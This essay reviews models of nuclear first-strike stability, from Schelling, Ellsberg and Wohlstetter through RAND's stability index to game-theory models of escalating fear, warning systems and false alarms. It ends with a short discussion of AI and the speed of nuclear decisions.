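In Schelling's table, a government with h above 1 values winning by surprise more than peace, so it would attack even if it were sure that its rival would not. Promising not to attack such a government does no good, but making its attack less likely to succeed may. Schelling supposed that an attack achieves surprise only with probability Q. This reduces the average value of striking alone to Qh, and the government attacks when it puts the risk of being attacked above 1 − Qh. If h is 1.25, the government always attacks when surprise is certain, but when the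 chance of surprise is 60 per cent, Qh is 0.75 and it attacks only if it puts that risk above 25 per cent.

A government that prefers peace may still attack out of fear, as the gunmen in Wohlstetter's duel would. Ellsberg showed that deterrence can fail even when a government would much rather have peace than strike first, if being struck would be much worse still and seems likely enough. Such a government will keep the peace if it feels safe, but new weapons aimed at its forces may lead it to attack.

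A third kind of government waits however much it fears an attack, because striking first would not help. Ellsberg's critical risk reaches 100 per cent when striking first is as bad as striking second. He thought the United States could bring the Soviet Union close to this point by replacing vulnerable weapons with submarines, airborne bombers, and protected or mobile missiles. He suggested in a footnote that the United States could go further by making Soviet leaders expect unrestrained retaliation if they struck first, but a campaign that avoided cities and sought a quick ceasefire if war began any other way. Striking first would then be worse for them than striking second. In this case the horror of nuclear war does keep the peace, because a government cannot reduce it by striking first.

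A government that would strike only if it feared an attack can come to prefer striking even without that fear. This would happen if a losing war abroad cut the value of waiting to 0.4, below the 0.5 from striking alone.

### An index for whole arsenals

By the 1980s each superpower had thousands of warheads on submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, and analysts wanted to compare different combinations of forces. They usually tested deterrence by asking whether the Soviet Union would lose more by attacking than by leaving things as they were. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general working at RAND, was dissatisfied with this test. In his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he argued that leaders in a crisis might instead compare striking first with striking second, and that the test had to cover both countries.

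*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. Kent and David Thaler then developed an index of it in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They first estimated what each side would have left after a first strike. The attacker begins with the targets that give the best return, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, then moves on to missiles in silos. Each side can use its remaining weapons against the other's "value", which includes population, industry and leadership. Each extra weapon does less damage than the one before. They estimated that 2,000 weapons could damage 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.

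The cost of the war to one side is then

C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(rival))

where D is the share of a country's value that the war destroys. The last term counts damage that the rival escapes as a cost, but gives it less weight because each side cares more about protecting itself. Kent chose the figure of 0.3, and the method works with other weights. If both countries lose 70 per cent of their value, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.09 = 0.79.

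Each side has one cost if it strikes first and another if it strikes second. The index multiplies the two sides' ratios:

index = (C(first)/C(second)) for the United States × (C(first)/C(second)) for the Soviet Union

An index of 1 means that neither side can reduce its cost by striking first, and 0 means that at least one side could avoid all cost by doing so. Suppose that whichever side strikes first loses 60 per cent of its value and destroys 80 per cent of its rival's. Striking first costs 0.66 and striking second costs 0.92, so each ratio is about 0.72 and the index is about 0.51.

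Each of these ratios is also Ellsberg's critical risk for a side that counts peace as no loss. In the example, a leader would have to think an attack more than 72 per cent likely before striking. The index can hide differences between the two sides, since a value of 0.51 could also come from a critical risk of 100 per cent for one side and 51 per cent for the other. Because it also counts peace as no loss, the index would not change if one side were losing a war abroad. Kent normally used it to compare alternative forces, not to judge how stable any one balance was.

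The index also covers only two countries. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the analysis to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form.

Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the forces of the late 1980s, but warned that merely cutting their numbers might reduce stability. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that building nationwide missile defences in competition with the other side's offensive forces would generally make the balance less stable. President Reagan had proposed such defences in 1983, and some supporters expected them to make it more stable.

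Kent's memoir explains why with a simplified case that leaves out bombers. The United States has 5,000 missile warheads, the Soviet Union has 7,000, and each has defences that can stop 3,800. If the United States strikes first, Soviet defences stop all 1,500 warheads that it can use against silos. The Soviet Union retaliates with 7,000 warheads, and 3,200 get through. If the Soviet Union strikes first with 5,000 warheads, 1,200 get through. The United States has 3,800 warheads left, most of them on submarines, and Soviet defences can stop them all. The Soviet Union can therefore escape missile damage, but only by striking first. Without defences, the 3,000 warheads on American submarines could devastate it whichever side struck first.

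Kent and Thaler found that the danger was greatest when both sides had defences of intermediate strength. Very strong defences on both sides would raise the index again, because neither country would suffer much whichever struck first.

### How leaders decide

In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), Paul Davis argued that calculations of this kind cover only part of the problem. Davis also worked at RAND, and Kent was one of his report's reviewers. He accepted that the indices were useful for comparing forces, but thought they left out how a leader would decide in a nuclear crisis. The indices measured incentives, which suggest a calculation of gain, but Davis thought leaders were more likely to feel compelled to act by desperation or fatalism. He also expected people in a crisis to give heavy weight to the worst case, or to seize on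 the best case if they were desperate, whereas peacetime analysts would use an average.

Davis reached this view partly by writing nine short scenarios and comparing them with psychological research on decision-making. In one, a leader who has always considered a first strike suicidal becomes convinced during a war that the enemy is about to launch one. Going first now seems obviously better to him than going second, and he attacks without being able to calculate how much better. In another, a leader has no hope of winning or even surviving, but wants to ensure the enemy is destroyed too and fears that his communications will fail before he can retaliate. The index with a weight of 0.3 would underestimate this leader's reason to strike, because he cares far more about damaging the enemy than that weight implies.

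Some of these leaders fit the threshold argument. Someone who believes that total war is inevitable and imminent puts P close to 1, and someone bent on revenge has unusual values. The formula can explain why they attack given those beliefs and values, but not how they came to hold them. It works less well for a leader who overlooks aims he would have remembered with more time or better advice, which Davis counted among the main forms of irrationality. The scenarios are imagined, so they are not evidence of how often any of this would happen.

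Kent had deliberately left such things out. He distinguished first-strike instability, which comes from the forces themselves, from the broader instability of a crisis, which also comes from stress, ambiguous information and misjudgement. He did not believe anyone could quantify the broader kind. Davis wanted a definition that included both. He proposed measuring stability by the probability that no first strike will occur over a long period, such as the next hundred years. That probability depends on how often dangerous situations arise and what leaders do in them. If each crisis carried a 1 per cent risk, 50 crises would carry a combined risk of about 40 per cent.

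Davis hoped that training and better staff work could prepare leaders to reject dangerous ideas, such as the belief that striking first must be better. But he acknowledged that highly unstable forces could make some of those ideas correct.

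## Testing whether fear of attack feeds on itself

The attack threshold takes the risk of attack as given, but in a crisis that risk depends partly on the rival's fear. Schelling illustrated the problem with a burglary. A householder hears a noise, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Either man might fire in self-defence even if the other was only thinking of doing the same.

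In a reciprocal fear of surprise attack, each side fears that the other will strike out of fear of being struck. The same pattern arises between business partners who could each run off with the firm's money, and in a gang whose members might inform on one another. The temptation to go first may be too weak on its own to make anyone act, yet it seems to grow as each person allows for the other's suspicion. Schelling asked whether it could grow this way between rational players who understood their situation.

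Schelling began by listing the suspicions one at a time. The householder would estimate the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, then the chance that the burglar thinks the householder really wants to, then the chance that the burglar thinks the householder suspects him of wanting to. Schelling gave up this approach because each estimate was a separate guess, so the list didn't show how one suspicion produces the next.

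### All or nothing

Schelling's second model gives each side a basic chance of attacking even when an attack is against its interests. A side's leader might be irrational or secretly prefer war, or someone might launch the force by mistake. Both basic chances are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Schelling also assumed that both sides will choose restraint if they can see that joint restraint is best for each of them.

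A side whose own basic chance is zero may still want to strike first out of fear, because its rival's is high, and the rival can foresee this. Schelling worked through three cases with h, the value of surprise, set at 0.5 on the same scale as before, where peace is worth 1 and a war in which both sides strike at once is worth 0.

Suppose each side has a basic chance of 20 per cent of attacking by mistake. If both choose to wait, the probability of peace is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Each side is as likely to surprise the other by mistake as to be surprised, so those two outcomes cancel, and waiting is worth 0.64. A side that chooses to attack gets 0.5 if its rival does not attack and nothing if it does, so attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. Both sides therefore wait. The chance of war is 36 per cent, which comes entirely from the two basic chances, so fear of attack does not raise it.

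The table gives the value of each choice when the other side chooses to wait.

| Basic chance, side A | Basic chance, side B | A waits | A attacks | B waits | B attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both wait |
| 20% | 80% | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | Both attack |
| 80% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |

In the second case, A does better by attacking because B is so likely to attack anyway. B would rather wait if A did, but B can work out that A will attack, so it attacks too. The third case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other chooses. Both end up with 0, although each would have had 0.04 if both had chosen to wait.

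The result depends on whether either basic chance exceeds the threshold of 1 − h, which is 50 per cent here. If A's basic chance is 20 per cent and B's is 49 per cent, both sides still wait, and the chance of war is 59 per cent, all of it from the basic chances. If B's rises to 51 per cent, war becomes certain. A's basic chance doesn't affect where this jump occurs, as long as it stays below the threshold.

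So fear in this model either adds nothing to the danger or makes an attack certain, rather than growing by degrees. Readers often miss this because Schelling's name is now associated with the spiral of suspicion he described at the start. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) presents its own model of such a spiral as confirming his argument about a vicious cycle. Schelling did find ways to produce a spiral, but only by changing the model.

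*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives almost the same answer, using a model in which each leader is either normal and prefers peace, or bad and always attacks. Peace is possible only if neither side thinks the other too likely to be bad, and with Schelling's values the limit on that probability is again 1 − h. Even if everyone knows that A is normal, A will attack if it has good reason to distrust B, and B will attack because it expects this.

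Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that without Schelling's assumption of joint restraint, mutual attack remains a possible outcome even when trust is high, because a side that is certain of being attacked does better to attack too. Schelling's players avoid this outcome because each is confident that the other will choose peace when peace is best for both. Schelling admitted that this confidence might fail if peace were only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

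### More turns

Schelling next let the two sides move in turn, with each turn standing for one more cycle of "he thinks I think". Suppose one side never attacks by mistake, but its rival has a 2 per cent chance of doing so at each turn. The chance of at least one such attack in n turns is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 49.7 per cent for 34 turns and 50.7 per cent for 35. With h at 0.5, the careful side waits if its rival has 34 turns left but attacks at once if its rival has 35.

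Here the danger comes from the number of chances for a mistake. A fixed total risk of 40 per cent can come from a single 40 per cent chance, ten chances of about 5 per cent each or a hundred of about 0.5 per cent each, and the careful side waits in every case. Thinking through more cycles of suspicion therefore makes no difference unless each cycle brings a new chance of attack.

The total matters, even though each side can decide again at every turn, because the sides in this game benefit from peace only if it lasts to the end. A government that also benefits from each month of peace has more reason to wait. But Schelling kept his threshold of 1 − h for this version. If a side that attacks in its own turn is certain to surprise the other, Ellsberg's lower threshold of one third fits better, and 21 turns would be enough.

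Taking turns can also make peace easier. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider a case in which the second side sees the first side's move and can answer it in time. The first side then gains nothing by attacking, because the second will attack in return. With the same values as before, the first side will open peacefully if it thinks the chance of a bad rival is below two thirds, compared with one half when both move at once. This advantage disappears if the second side mistakes more than a third of peaceful moves for attacks. It would also disappear if the first attack destroyed the forces needed to answer it.

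### Nerves and divided governments

Schelling derived the gradual spiral by assuming that the householder and the burglar shoot from nervousness. The more likely the burglar seems to shoot, the more frightened the householder becomes, and the more likely he is to shoot. The burglar sees this and becomes more frightened too.

Suppose each man's chance of shooting is 5 per cent plus half of the other's chance. The two chances rise together from 5 to 7.5 per cent, then to 8.75, and settle at 10. If each man adds nine tenths of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 50 per cent. If each adds all of it, they keep rising until someone is certain to shoot. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic comes from the Keynesian models Schelling drew on. The men in this version never choose the better of two actions, so the spiral is weak evidence of how rational leaders would act.

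A government can behave like the nervous householder even if everyone in it is calm. Schelling imagined a group that decides by vote, whose members would each attack at a different level of risk. As the apparent risk rises, more of them favour attacking. If chance also affects the result, perhaps because some members are absent, the probability of a majority for attack rises gradually with the probability of an enemy attack. Two such governments can gradually increase each other's fear of attack. A single rational leader can behave the same way when an imperfect warning system might set off an attack by mistake.

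### Private motives

In all these models, each side knows how likely the other is to attack unprovoked, but real governments have to guess at each other's motives. This uncertainty alone does not produce a spiral, since the leaders in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model are also unsure whether they face a normal rival or a bad one. The spiral appears when leaders differ by small degrees in how likely an attack must seem before they strike first. Some would strike anyway, some would strike if there were a slight risk of being attacked, and others would need to be almost certain of an attack.

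Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, give the simplest version. Each leader loses something by attacking, and only he knows how much. This loss may be political or moral as well as military. An attacker also gains something if the rival has waited. A leader who waits while the rival attacks suffers a separate loss, and peace is worth 0 to both.

Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9, the gain from attacking alone is 1, and the loss from being caught waiting is 10. One leader in nine has a cost below 1 and attacks whatever he expects his rival to do, because the gain by itself covers the cost.

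A leader whose cost is 1.5 would wait if he were sure that his rival would wait. But there is at least a one in nine chance that the rival is one of those who attack anyway, so waiting loses him 10/9, or about 1.1, on average. Attacking costs him 1.5 but gives him an eight in nine chance of gaining 1, for an average loss of about 0.6. He therefore attacks, and so does every other leader whose cost is below 2.

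Every leader can follow this reasoning, so they all now expect at least two leaders in nine to attack. That is enough to make leaders with costs up to 3 attack, which raises the expected share to three in nine. The reasoning repeats until, at the ninth step, even the most reluctant leader attacks. Each leader correctly expects the other to attack, although eight in nine would have kept the peace with a rival they trusted.

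The leaders who start the chain can be very rare. If the gain from attacking alone were 0.01 instead of 1, only one leader in 900 would attack unprovoked. The chain would take more steps but would still reach everyone.

### Where the chain stops

It stops early if some leaders would rather suffer an attack than take part in one. In the example, these are leaders whose cost of attacking is above 10. The table shows what happens when costs are spread over a wider range, with the gain and loss unchanged.

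| Highest possible cost | Would never attack | Would attack unprovoked | Attack once fear has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| 12 | 17% | 8% | 33% |
| 18 | 44% | 6% | 11% |

In the middle row, fear raises the share of leaders who attack to four times its initial level, where it levels off. The chance that at least one of two such leaders attacks rises from 16 to 56 per cent.

The chain may also stop because too few leaders are close to the point of attacking. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, where the choice is whether to build new weapons, Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for everyone to join an arms race, however rare the leaders who would start one:

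F(c) × d ≥ c for every cost c

Let d be the loss from being caught without the weapons, and F(c) the share of leaders whose cost of building them is c or less. If everyone with a lower cost builds, a leader with cost c can expect to lose F(c)d by holding back. If F(c)d is at least c for every leader, there is no cost level at which the chain can stop. Costs spread evenly from 0 to 9 satisfy this condition when d is 10.

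Suppose instead that low costs are rare, so that the share of leaders with a cost below c is (c/9)² rather than c/9. Only 1.2 per cent of leaders now attack unprovoked, and fear raises the share to just 1.6 per cent. A leader whose cost is 3 has little reason to attack, because so few leaders have lower costs. Peace is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because all the leaders would still attack if they were convinced that everyone else would.

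Better knowledge of the other side has a similar effect. If each government knows its rival's cost to within a narrow range around 5, almost no government has a cost low enough to start the chain. Making just one leader's cost public is enough to stop it. Suppose everyone knows that B's cost is 5 in the original example. B faces a one in nine chance of an unprovoked attack, which would make B attack only if its cost were below 2. A can work this out, so it does not fear B and attacks only if its own cost is below 1. In this respect Schelling's result survives, because each side's fear is limited when it knows its rival's motives.

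Talking can stop the chain too, even though every leader has a reason to sound peaceful, since each wants the other to hold back. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, each leader announces that he is a hawk or a dove. The most peaceful leaders say "dove" and mean it, while the most aggressive say it to deceive. Leaders in between say "hawk", because they most want to know what the other will do. If both say "hawk", both hold back, since each has shown that he is not one of those who attack regardless. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", neither is one of the leaders in between, so fear of the few deceivers can't spread through that group, and peaceful leaders take the risk of trusting each other.

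Talking works only if leaders who would attack regardless are very rare. Baliga and Sjöström say that their results on talking do not apply to starting a war when the advantage of moving first is large, because reassurance would not stop a leader who would attack even a peaceful rival. Talking would also not fix a faulty warning system.

Outsiders can restart the chain of fear. *The Hobbesian Trap* adds an extremist who knows how aggressive his own country's leader is and wants him to attack. The paper's example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped to spark the second Palestinian uprising. The extremist makes a provocative gesture only when it will tip his leader into attacking, so the other country has reason to fear it. When costs range from 0 to 12, the chance that the other country attacks rises from 33 to 83 per cent after the gesture.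 If the extremist stays quiet, it still rises to 56 per cent, because his silence may mean that his leader needs no encouragement.

### Almost the same information

Fear can matter even when both sides have the same motives and nearly the same information. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) compare a case where two groups know exactly what peace is worth with one where each group makes its own very accurate estimate of it.

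When both know the value of peace exactly, peace can last as long as it is worth at least as much as attacking a peaceful neighbour. The harm from being caught unprepared does not affect this condition, because neither side expects to be caught. When the estimates are separate and the two sides have equal forces, peace survives only if

value of peace − value of striking alone > value of both striking − value of being struck

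A group whose estimate of the value of peace is low enough will attack no matter what it expects its neighbour to do. A group with a slightly higher estimate fears that its neighbour's estimate is that low, which gives it a reason to attack too, and the same reasoning extends to groups with still higher estimates. A group at the borderline between attacking and keeping the peace thinks its neighbour's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it expects an attack with a probability of about one half. Peace therefore has to be worth choosing even when the chance of being attacked is that high. This remains true however accurate the estimates become, as long as they are not identical.

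Schelling's values give a much stricter test under this condition. If neither side has any basic chance of attacking, peace now requires h to be below 0.5 instead of below 1. If both sides have the same basic chance, the highest chance at which peace holds falls from 1 − h to 1 − 2h. This limit falls only from 90 to 80 per cent when h is 0.1, but from 70 to 40 per cent when h is 0.3, and from 50 per cent to zero when h is 0.5. Schelling's safe case, with a basic chance of 20 per cent on each side, is no longer safe, because the left side of the condition is 0.64 − 0.40, or 0.24, which is less than the 0.40 on the right.

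Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that more weapons can make peace either more or less secure. More weapons make war worse for an attacker, which discourages attacks motivated by greed. But if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more, they also increase the fear of being attacked. In their model, semi-automatic guns may therefore encourage war, while very large nuclear arsenals may prevent it. The conclusion about nuclear weapons assumes that with enough of them, it hardly matters who strikes first. Wohlstetter's main argument was that this assumption fails for large but vulnerable forces.

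Unequal forces can also make a first strike less likely in their model. A much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker one gains little by launching one, so neither has much reason to attack out of fear. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive.

### How far the fear is rational

The leaders in these private-information models reason correctly, so a spiral of fear can occur without any error of reasoning. But it can occur only if fear makes leaders more willing to attack, and fear often has the opposite effect. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) model two states that can each seize disputed land and dare the other to resist. When war would be very destructive, a state that expects its rival to make such a move is more inclined to hold back, as in a game of chicken. Baliga and Sjöström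 interpret much of the Cold War this way. They add in a footnote that the result depends on being able to avoid war by giving way. If a surprise attack would start a war automatically, and moving first brings a large advantage, fear could again push both sides towards attacking.

Scholars also disagree about how often peaceful states fall into such spirals. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report that the political scientist Andrew Kydd thinks spirals probably account for few conflicts, and for fewer as information improves. They reply that this holds for a single encounter but may not hold over many. In their model, governments take turns to move first, and a peaceful move sometimes looks hostile. If both sides know when this has happened, two peaceful governments eventually learn to trust each other. But if a government doesn't know that its rival has misread it, it takes the rival's hostile move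 at the start of the next round as proof of bad intentions. The two can end up in permanent conflict, and the chance of this can remain substantial even when misreadings are very rare. However, the governments in the model care only about the current round, so they never accept a risk now to build trust for later, whereas real governments sometimes do.

Experiments suggest that people may begin with too much fear. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), pairs of players built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could disable the other, who lost everything earned so far and could no longer strike back. The experiment found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* also found that some people will pay to attack in supposed self-defence when staying passive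 would clearly earn them more. Players in a laboratory are a weak guide to governments, which have advisers, intelligence services and far more to lose. But if leaders make the same mistake, they may reason correctly from an exaggerated fear of attack, and so still be rational in the sense used in nuclear strategy.

The damage from that mistake depends on how vulnerable the forces are. In the example where costs run from 0 to 9, protecting a country's weapons would reduce its loss from being caught waiting. If that loss fell from 10 to 5 on both sides and the gain from striking alone stayed the same, the share of leaders who attack would fall from 100 to 20 per cent. Leaders still wouldn't know each other's motives, and one in nine would attack even without fearing an attack, but most of the others would wait.

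## Judging a warning when forces may not survive

A government whose missiles can survive an attack can wait for explosions to confirm a warning. One whose missiles would not survive has to decide whether to launch while the warning may still be false, because proof would come too late. As Schelling observed, a rival that knows this has a reason to act hastily too.

Warnings also let fear grow gradually between rational leaders. In Schelling's all-or-nothing model, each leader chose between attacking and waiting. A leader who relies on a warning system also has to decide how much evidence to require before attacking. Requiring less makes it harder for the enemy to surprise the country, but it increases the chance that the country will go to war over a false alarm, such as a seagull on a radar screen.

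### Schelling's warning model

Schelling described each side's warning system with two probabilities. R, its reliability, is the probability that it will identify a real attack in time to prevent surprise. B is the probability that a false alarm will lead its owner to attack by mistake in a given period. More money or ingenuity can improve both, but with any given equipment, B rises with R, because a side that wants to miss fewer attacks must act on weaker evidence and is then more likely to attack by mistake.

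Each side also has its basic chance, A, of attacking for other reasons. Its total chance of attacking is then P = A + B − AB. If P* and R* are the rival's figures, the situation is worth

V = (1 − P)(1 − P*) + P(1 − P*)h(1 − R*) − P*(1 − P)h(1 − R)

to the side making the choice. The first term is the chance of peace, which is worth 1. The second is the gain from attacking a rival whose warning system fails, and the third is the loss from being surprised in the same way. As before, h is the value of surprise, and a war without surprise is worth 0.

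Suppose h is 0.5 and each side has a 10 per cent basic chance of attack. Each side can either do without a warning system or have one that catches 80 per cent of attacks but carries a 4 per cent risk of a mistaken attack. The table shows what each choice is worth to one side.

| | Rival has no system | Rival has a system |
|---|---|---|
| **This side has no system** | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| **This side has a system** | 0.83 | 0.75 |

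Schelling recognised the choice of whether to install a warning system as another prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better with one whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither had one. When the two sides are alike, each is as likely to achieve surprise as to suffer it, so the last two terms of the formula cancel, leaving only the chance of peace. That chance falls from 81 to 75 per cent when both install systems.

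The dilemma depends on vulnerability. If the forces on both sides are secure enough to bring h down to 0.1, a side that installs the same system lowers its own result from 0.81 to 0.79 if its rival has none, and from 0.77 to 0.75 if its rival has one. Neither side would want a system that made so many mistakes, because being surprised would do it so little harm.

A side that can adjust its system finely should keep relaxing its standard of evidence until the extra false alarms outweigh the extra protection. In Schelling's model, the most B it should accept for each extra unit of R is

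P*h(1 − B) / [(1 − P*)(1 − h(1 − R*)) − P*h(1 − R)]

Suppose that both systems catch 80 per cent of attacks, this side's B is 4 per cent and h is 0.5. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking, this side should accept an increase in B of up to 0.06 of a percentage point to raise R by one point. If the chance is 30 per cent, the limit is 0.24 of a point. The limit rises steeply as the chance nears the level at which this side would do better to attack outright than to wait.

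A frightened side that relaxes its standard becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to relax its own. As with the nervous householder and burglar, the two sides' false-alarm rates may settle or keep climbing, depending on how strongly each responds to the other. But Schelling noted that a rival with a more reliable system is harder to surprise, so a mistaken attack on it would be worse for the attacker, which is a reason for more care. In this model, fear of attack therefore usually, but not always, raises the false-alarm rate.

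### Why restraint is hard to agree

Both sides would gain from an agreement to demand more evidence. If they have the same basic chance of attacking and must adopt identical systems, the best agreement in the model is to have no warning systems at all. That conclusion is not fully persuasive, because the model treats the basic chance as fixed, so a good warning system never deters a deliberate attack. Schelling did allow for governments that value a successful surprise more than peace. If h is 1.25, for example, each side must be able to catch more than a fifth of attacks, or the other will prefer to strike even if it has no fear of being attacked. Deterrence then requires accepting some risk of false alarm.

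A bigger obstacle is that neither side can see whether the other is keeping the agreement. An inspector could count radars, but R and B also depend on how long leaders would wait to be sure and what risks they would accept in an emergency. The leaders themselves may not know this until the emergency comes. The only possible consequence of a broken promise is war, and by then it is too late to complain. Governments may also find it politically difficult to negotiate over their own chance of attacking irrationally, because they would have to admit that the chance exists.

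Restraint is even harder when the rivals have other enemies. Schelling compared the problem to two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building. Each is ready to shoot a burglar on sight, and so may shoot his colleague by mistake. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait a little longer before firing, but neither can wait too long when there may be a burglar in the building.

Schelling pointed out that some improvements in warning systems would lead both sides to choose higher false-alarm rates. This can happen if each side uses the better equipment mainly to detect more attacks.

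### What an alarm tells a leader

In the model, a false alarm leads straight to an attack, but a real leader can consider how likely an alarm is to be true. That probability depends on how likely an attack by the rival was before the alarm sounded.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. If the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 10,000, a million days would include about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,100 alarms would be real, so the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is about 9 per cent.

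Now suppose a crisis has raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100. A million such days would include 10,000 attacks. The warning system would detect 9,900 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so the same alarm would now mean a 91 per cent chance of attack.

Whether a leader should act on it depends on the attack threshold.

| Chance of attack that day, before the alarm | Chance of attack after the alarm | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 95% |
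|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | Wait | Wait |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | Strike | Wait |

With Schelling's values, a threshold of 50 per cent corresponds to an h of 0.5, and a threshold of 95 per cent to an h of 0.05. The leader with secure forces can wait both in quiet times and during the crisis, while the leader with more vulnerable forces attacks during the crisis. This attack has a 9 per cent chance of starting a war that nobody else had begun. If both forces were so vulnerable that the threshold was 10 per cent, even the alarm in quiet times would nearly justify an attack.

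An alarm multiplies the odds of attack by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, which is 990 for this system. After an alarm, the probability of attack reaches the 50 per cent threshold if the daily chance was about 1 in 1,000 beforehand, and the 95 per cent threshold if it was about 1 in 53.

These figures hold only if false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in quiet times, which is optimistic because both sides will be moving forces and watching each other more closely. Wohlstetter worried in 1958 that the "rising noise level of alarms" and the shrinking time for decisions would make governments more likely to misread each other. If false alarms become ten times as common in a crisis, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 91 to 50 per cent, but a leader who assumes the peacetime rate will still put it at 91.

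Waiting for a reading from a second sensor is very valuable. If that sensor is as accurate as the first, its errors are unrelated, and it also sounds, the chance of attack rises from 9 per cent to 99 per cent. If it stays silent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. A government with secure forces has time to wait for the second reading, but one whose missiles may be destroyed within minutes may have to decide on the first alarm alone.

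### Bombers that turn back

Leaders with vulnerable forces may have a less drastic option than attacking. In the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command could send its bombers into the air on a serious but uncertain warning and decide later whether to attack. A needless take-off does much less harm than a needless war, so much weaker evidence can justify it. If a needless take-off does only a hundredth as much harm as being caught on the ground, sending the bombers up makes sense once the chance of attack is above about 1 per cent.

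The arrangement is safe only if the bombers have the right standing orders. Under the procedure the Air Force called "fail-safe", and later "positive control", they flew part of the way and then returned unless they received a specific order to continue. Wohlstetter compared this with two alternatives. Bombers could fly towards their targets unless recalled, but then a single crew that missed the message might start a war. Or they could stay on the ground until the evidence was beyond doubt, which would make them easier to destroy and so make an attack more likely.

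Suppose there are 500 bombers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a radio message. Under fail-safe, crews turn back unless they are ordered to continue, so a false alarm does no harm. In a real attack, an average of half a bomber would miss the order and turn back. If the bombers instead continue unless recalled, each false alarm carries a 39 per cent chance that at least one flies on. Over ten false alarms, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent. Wohlstetter warned that with hundreds of aircraft and repeated alarms, accidental war would become almost certain.

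Fail-safe depends on a command that survives to send the order to continue. Scattered radio failures would turn back only a few bombers, but if an attack destroyed the headquarters before it could send the order, the whole force might turn back. Fail-safe therefore suits a country with vulnerable bombers better than one with a vulnerable command. It also can't be used for missiles, so a country that depends on vulnerable missiles faces the hardest choice about whether to act on a warning.

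Bombers with safeguards against a mistaken attack can still alarm the other side. Schelling quoted Gromyko's warning that meteors on radar screens might lead both countries to send up their bombers. Each fleet would then notice the other over the Arctic and conclude that a real attack was under way. The United States replied that it had flown such missions only in planned exercises and would not launch bombers in response to alarms that were so often false. Wohlstetter accepted this but noted that an outside observer could not tell a fail-safe flight's final destination.

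### The risks of being ready

Wohlstetter wrote that alertness, dispersal and mobility help to deter a deliberate attack but also increase the risk of an unintended war, to a smaller but still significant extent. He wrote that such a war could result from mechanical or electronic failures, erratic behaviour by individuals, perhaps quite low in the chain of command, or governments' misjudgements of what the enemy means to do. In 1958, B-47 bombers had accidents at Sidi Slimane in Morocco and at Florence, South Carolina, and Nike air-defence missiles exploded in an accident that, according to an army officer, had been thought impossible.

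Wohlstetter didn't think these accidents were likely to be mistaken for an attack, but they showed that elaborate precautions could fail. He expected more failures as weapons spread and were kept more ready to fire. He wanted to reduce the risk of accidents wherever doing so would not make a surprise attack correspondingly easier. Fail-safe met that test because it let bombers escape an attack without committing them to launch one. Keeping more armed bombers in the air met it less clearly.

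Schelling also pointed out that a country can keep its aircraft in the air, its people in shelters and its crews on duty around the clock only for a short time. An enemy that sees these preparations may be deterred, or may just wait until the fuel runs low and the pilots are tired. A government that expects this may feel that it has to strike before its own readiness fades. A warning that at first gave it a safer option could therefore leave it with a strong reason to attack a few days later. Schelling advised choosing an alert that the country could keep up for longer, even if it offered less protection at its peak.

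### Decisions at machine speed

Computers could give leaders more time to judge a warning or put them under more pressure to act on one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders within minutes has more reason to accept software that is fast but not fully reliable. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than countries with more secure forces.

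Conventional war could add to the pressure if AI lets armies fight faster, because leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could encourage launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It could also encourage governments to authorise lower commanders in advance to fire. But software that recognises a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to check the warning, reducing the pressure to strike hastily.

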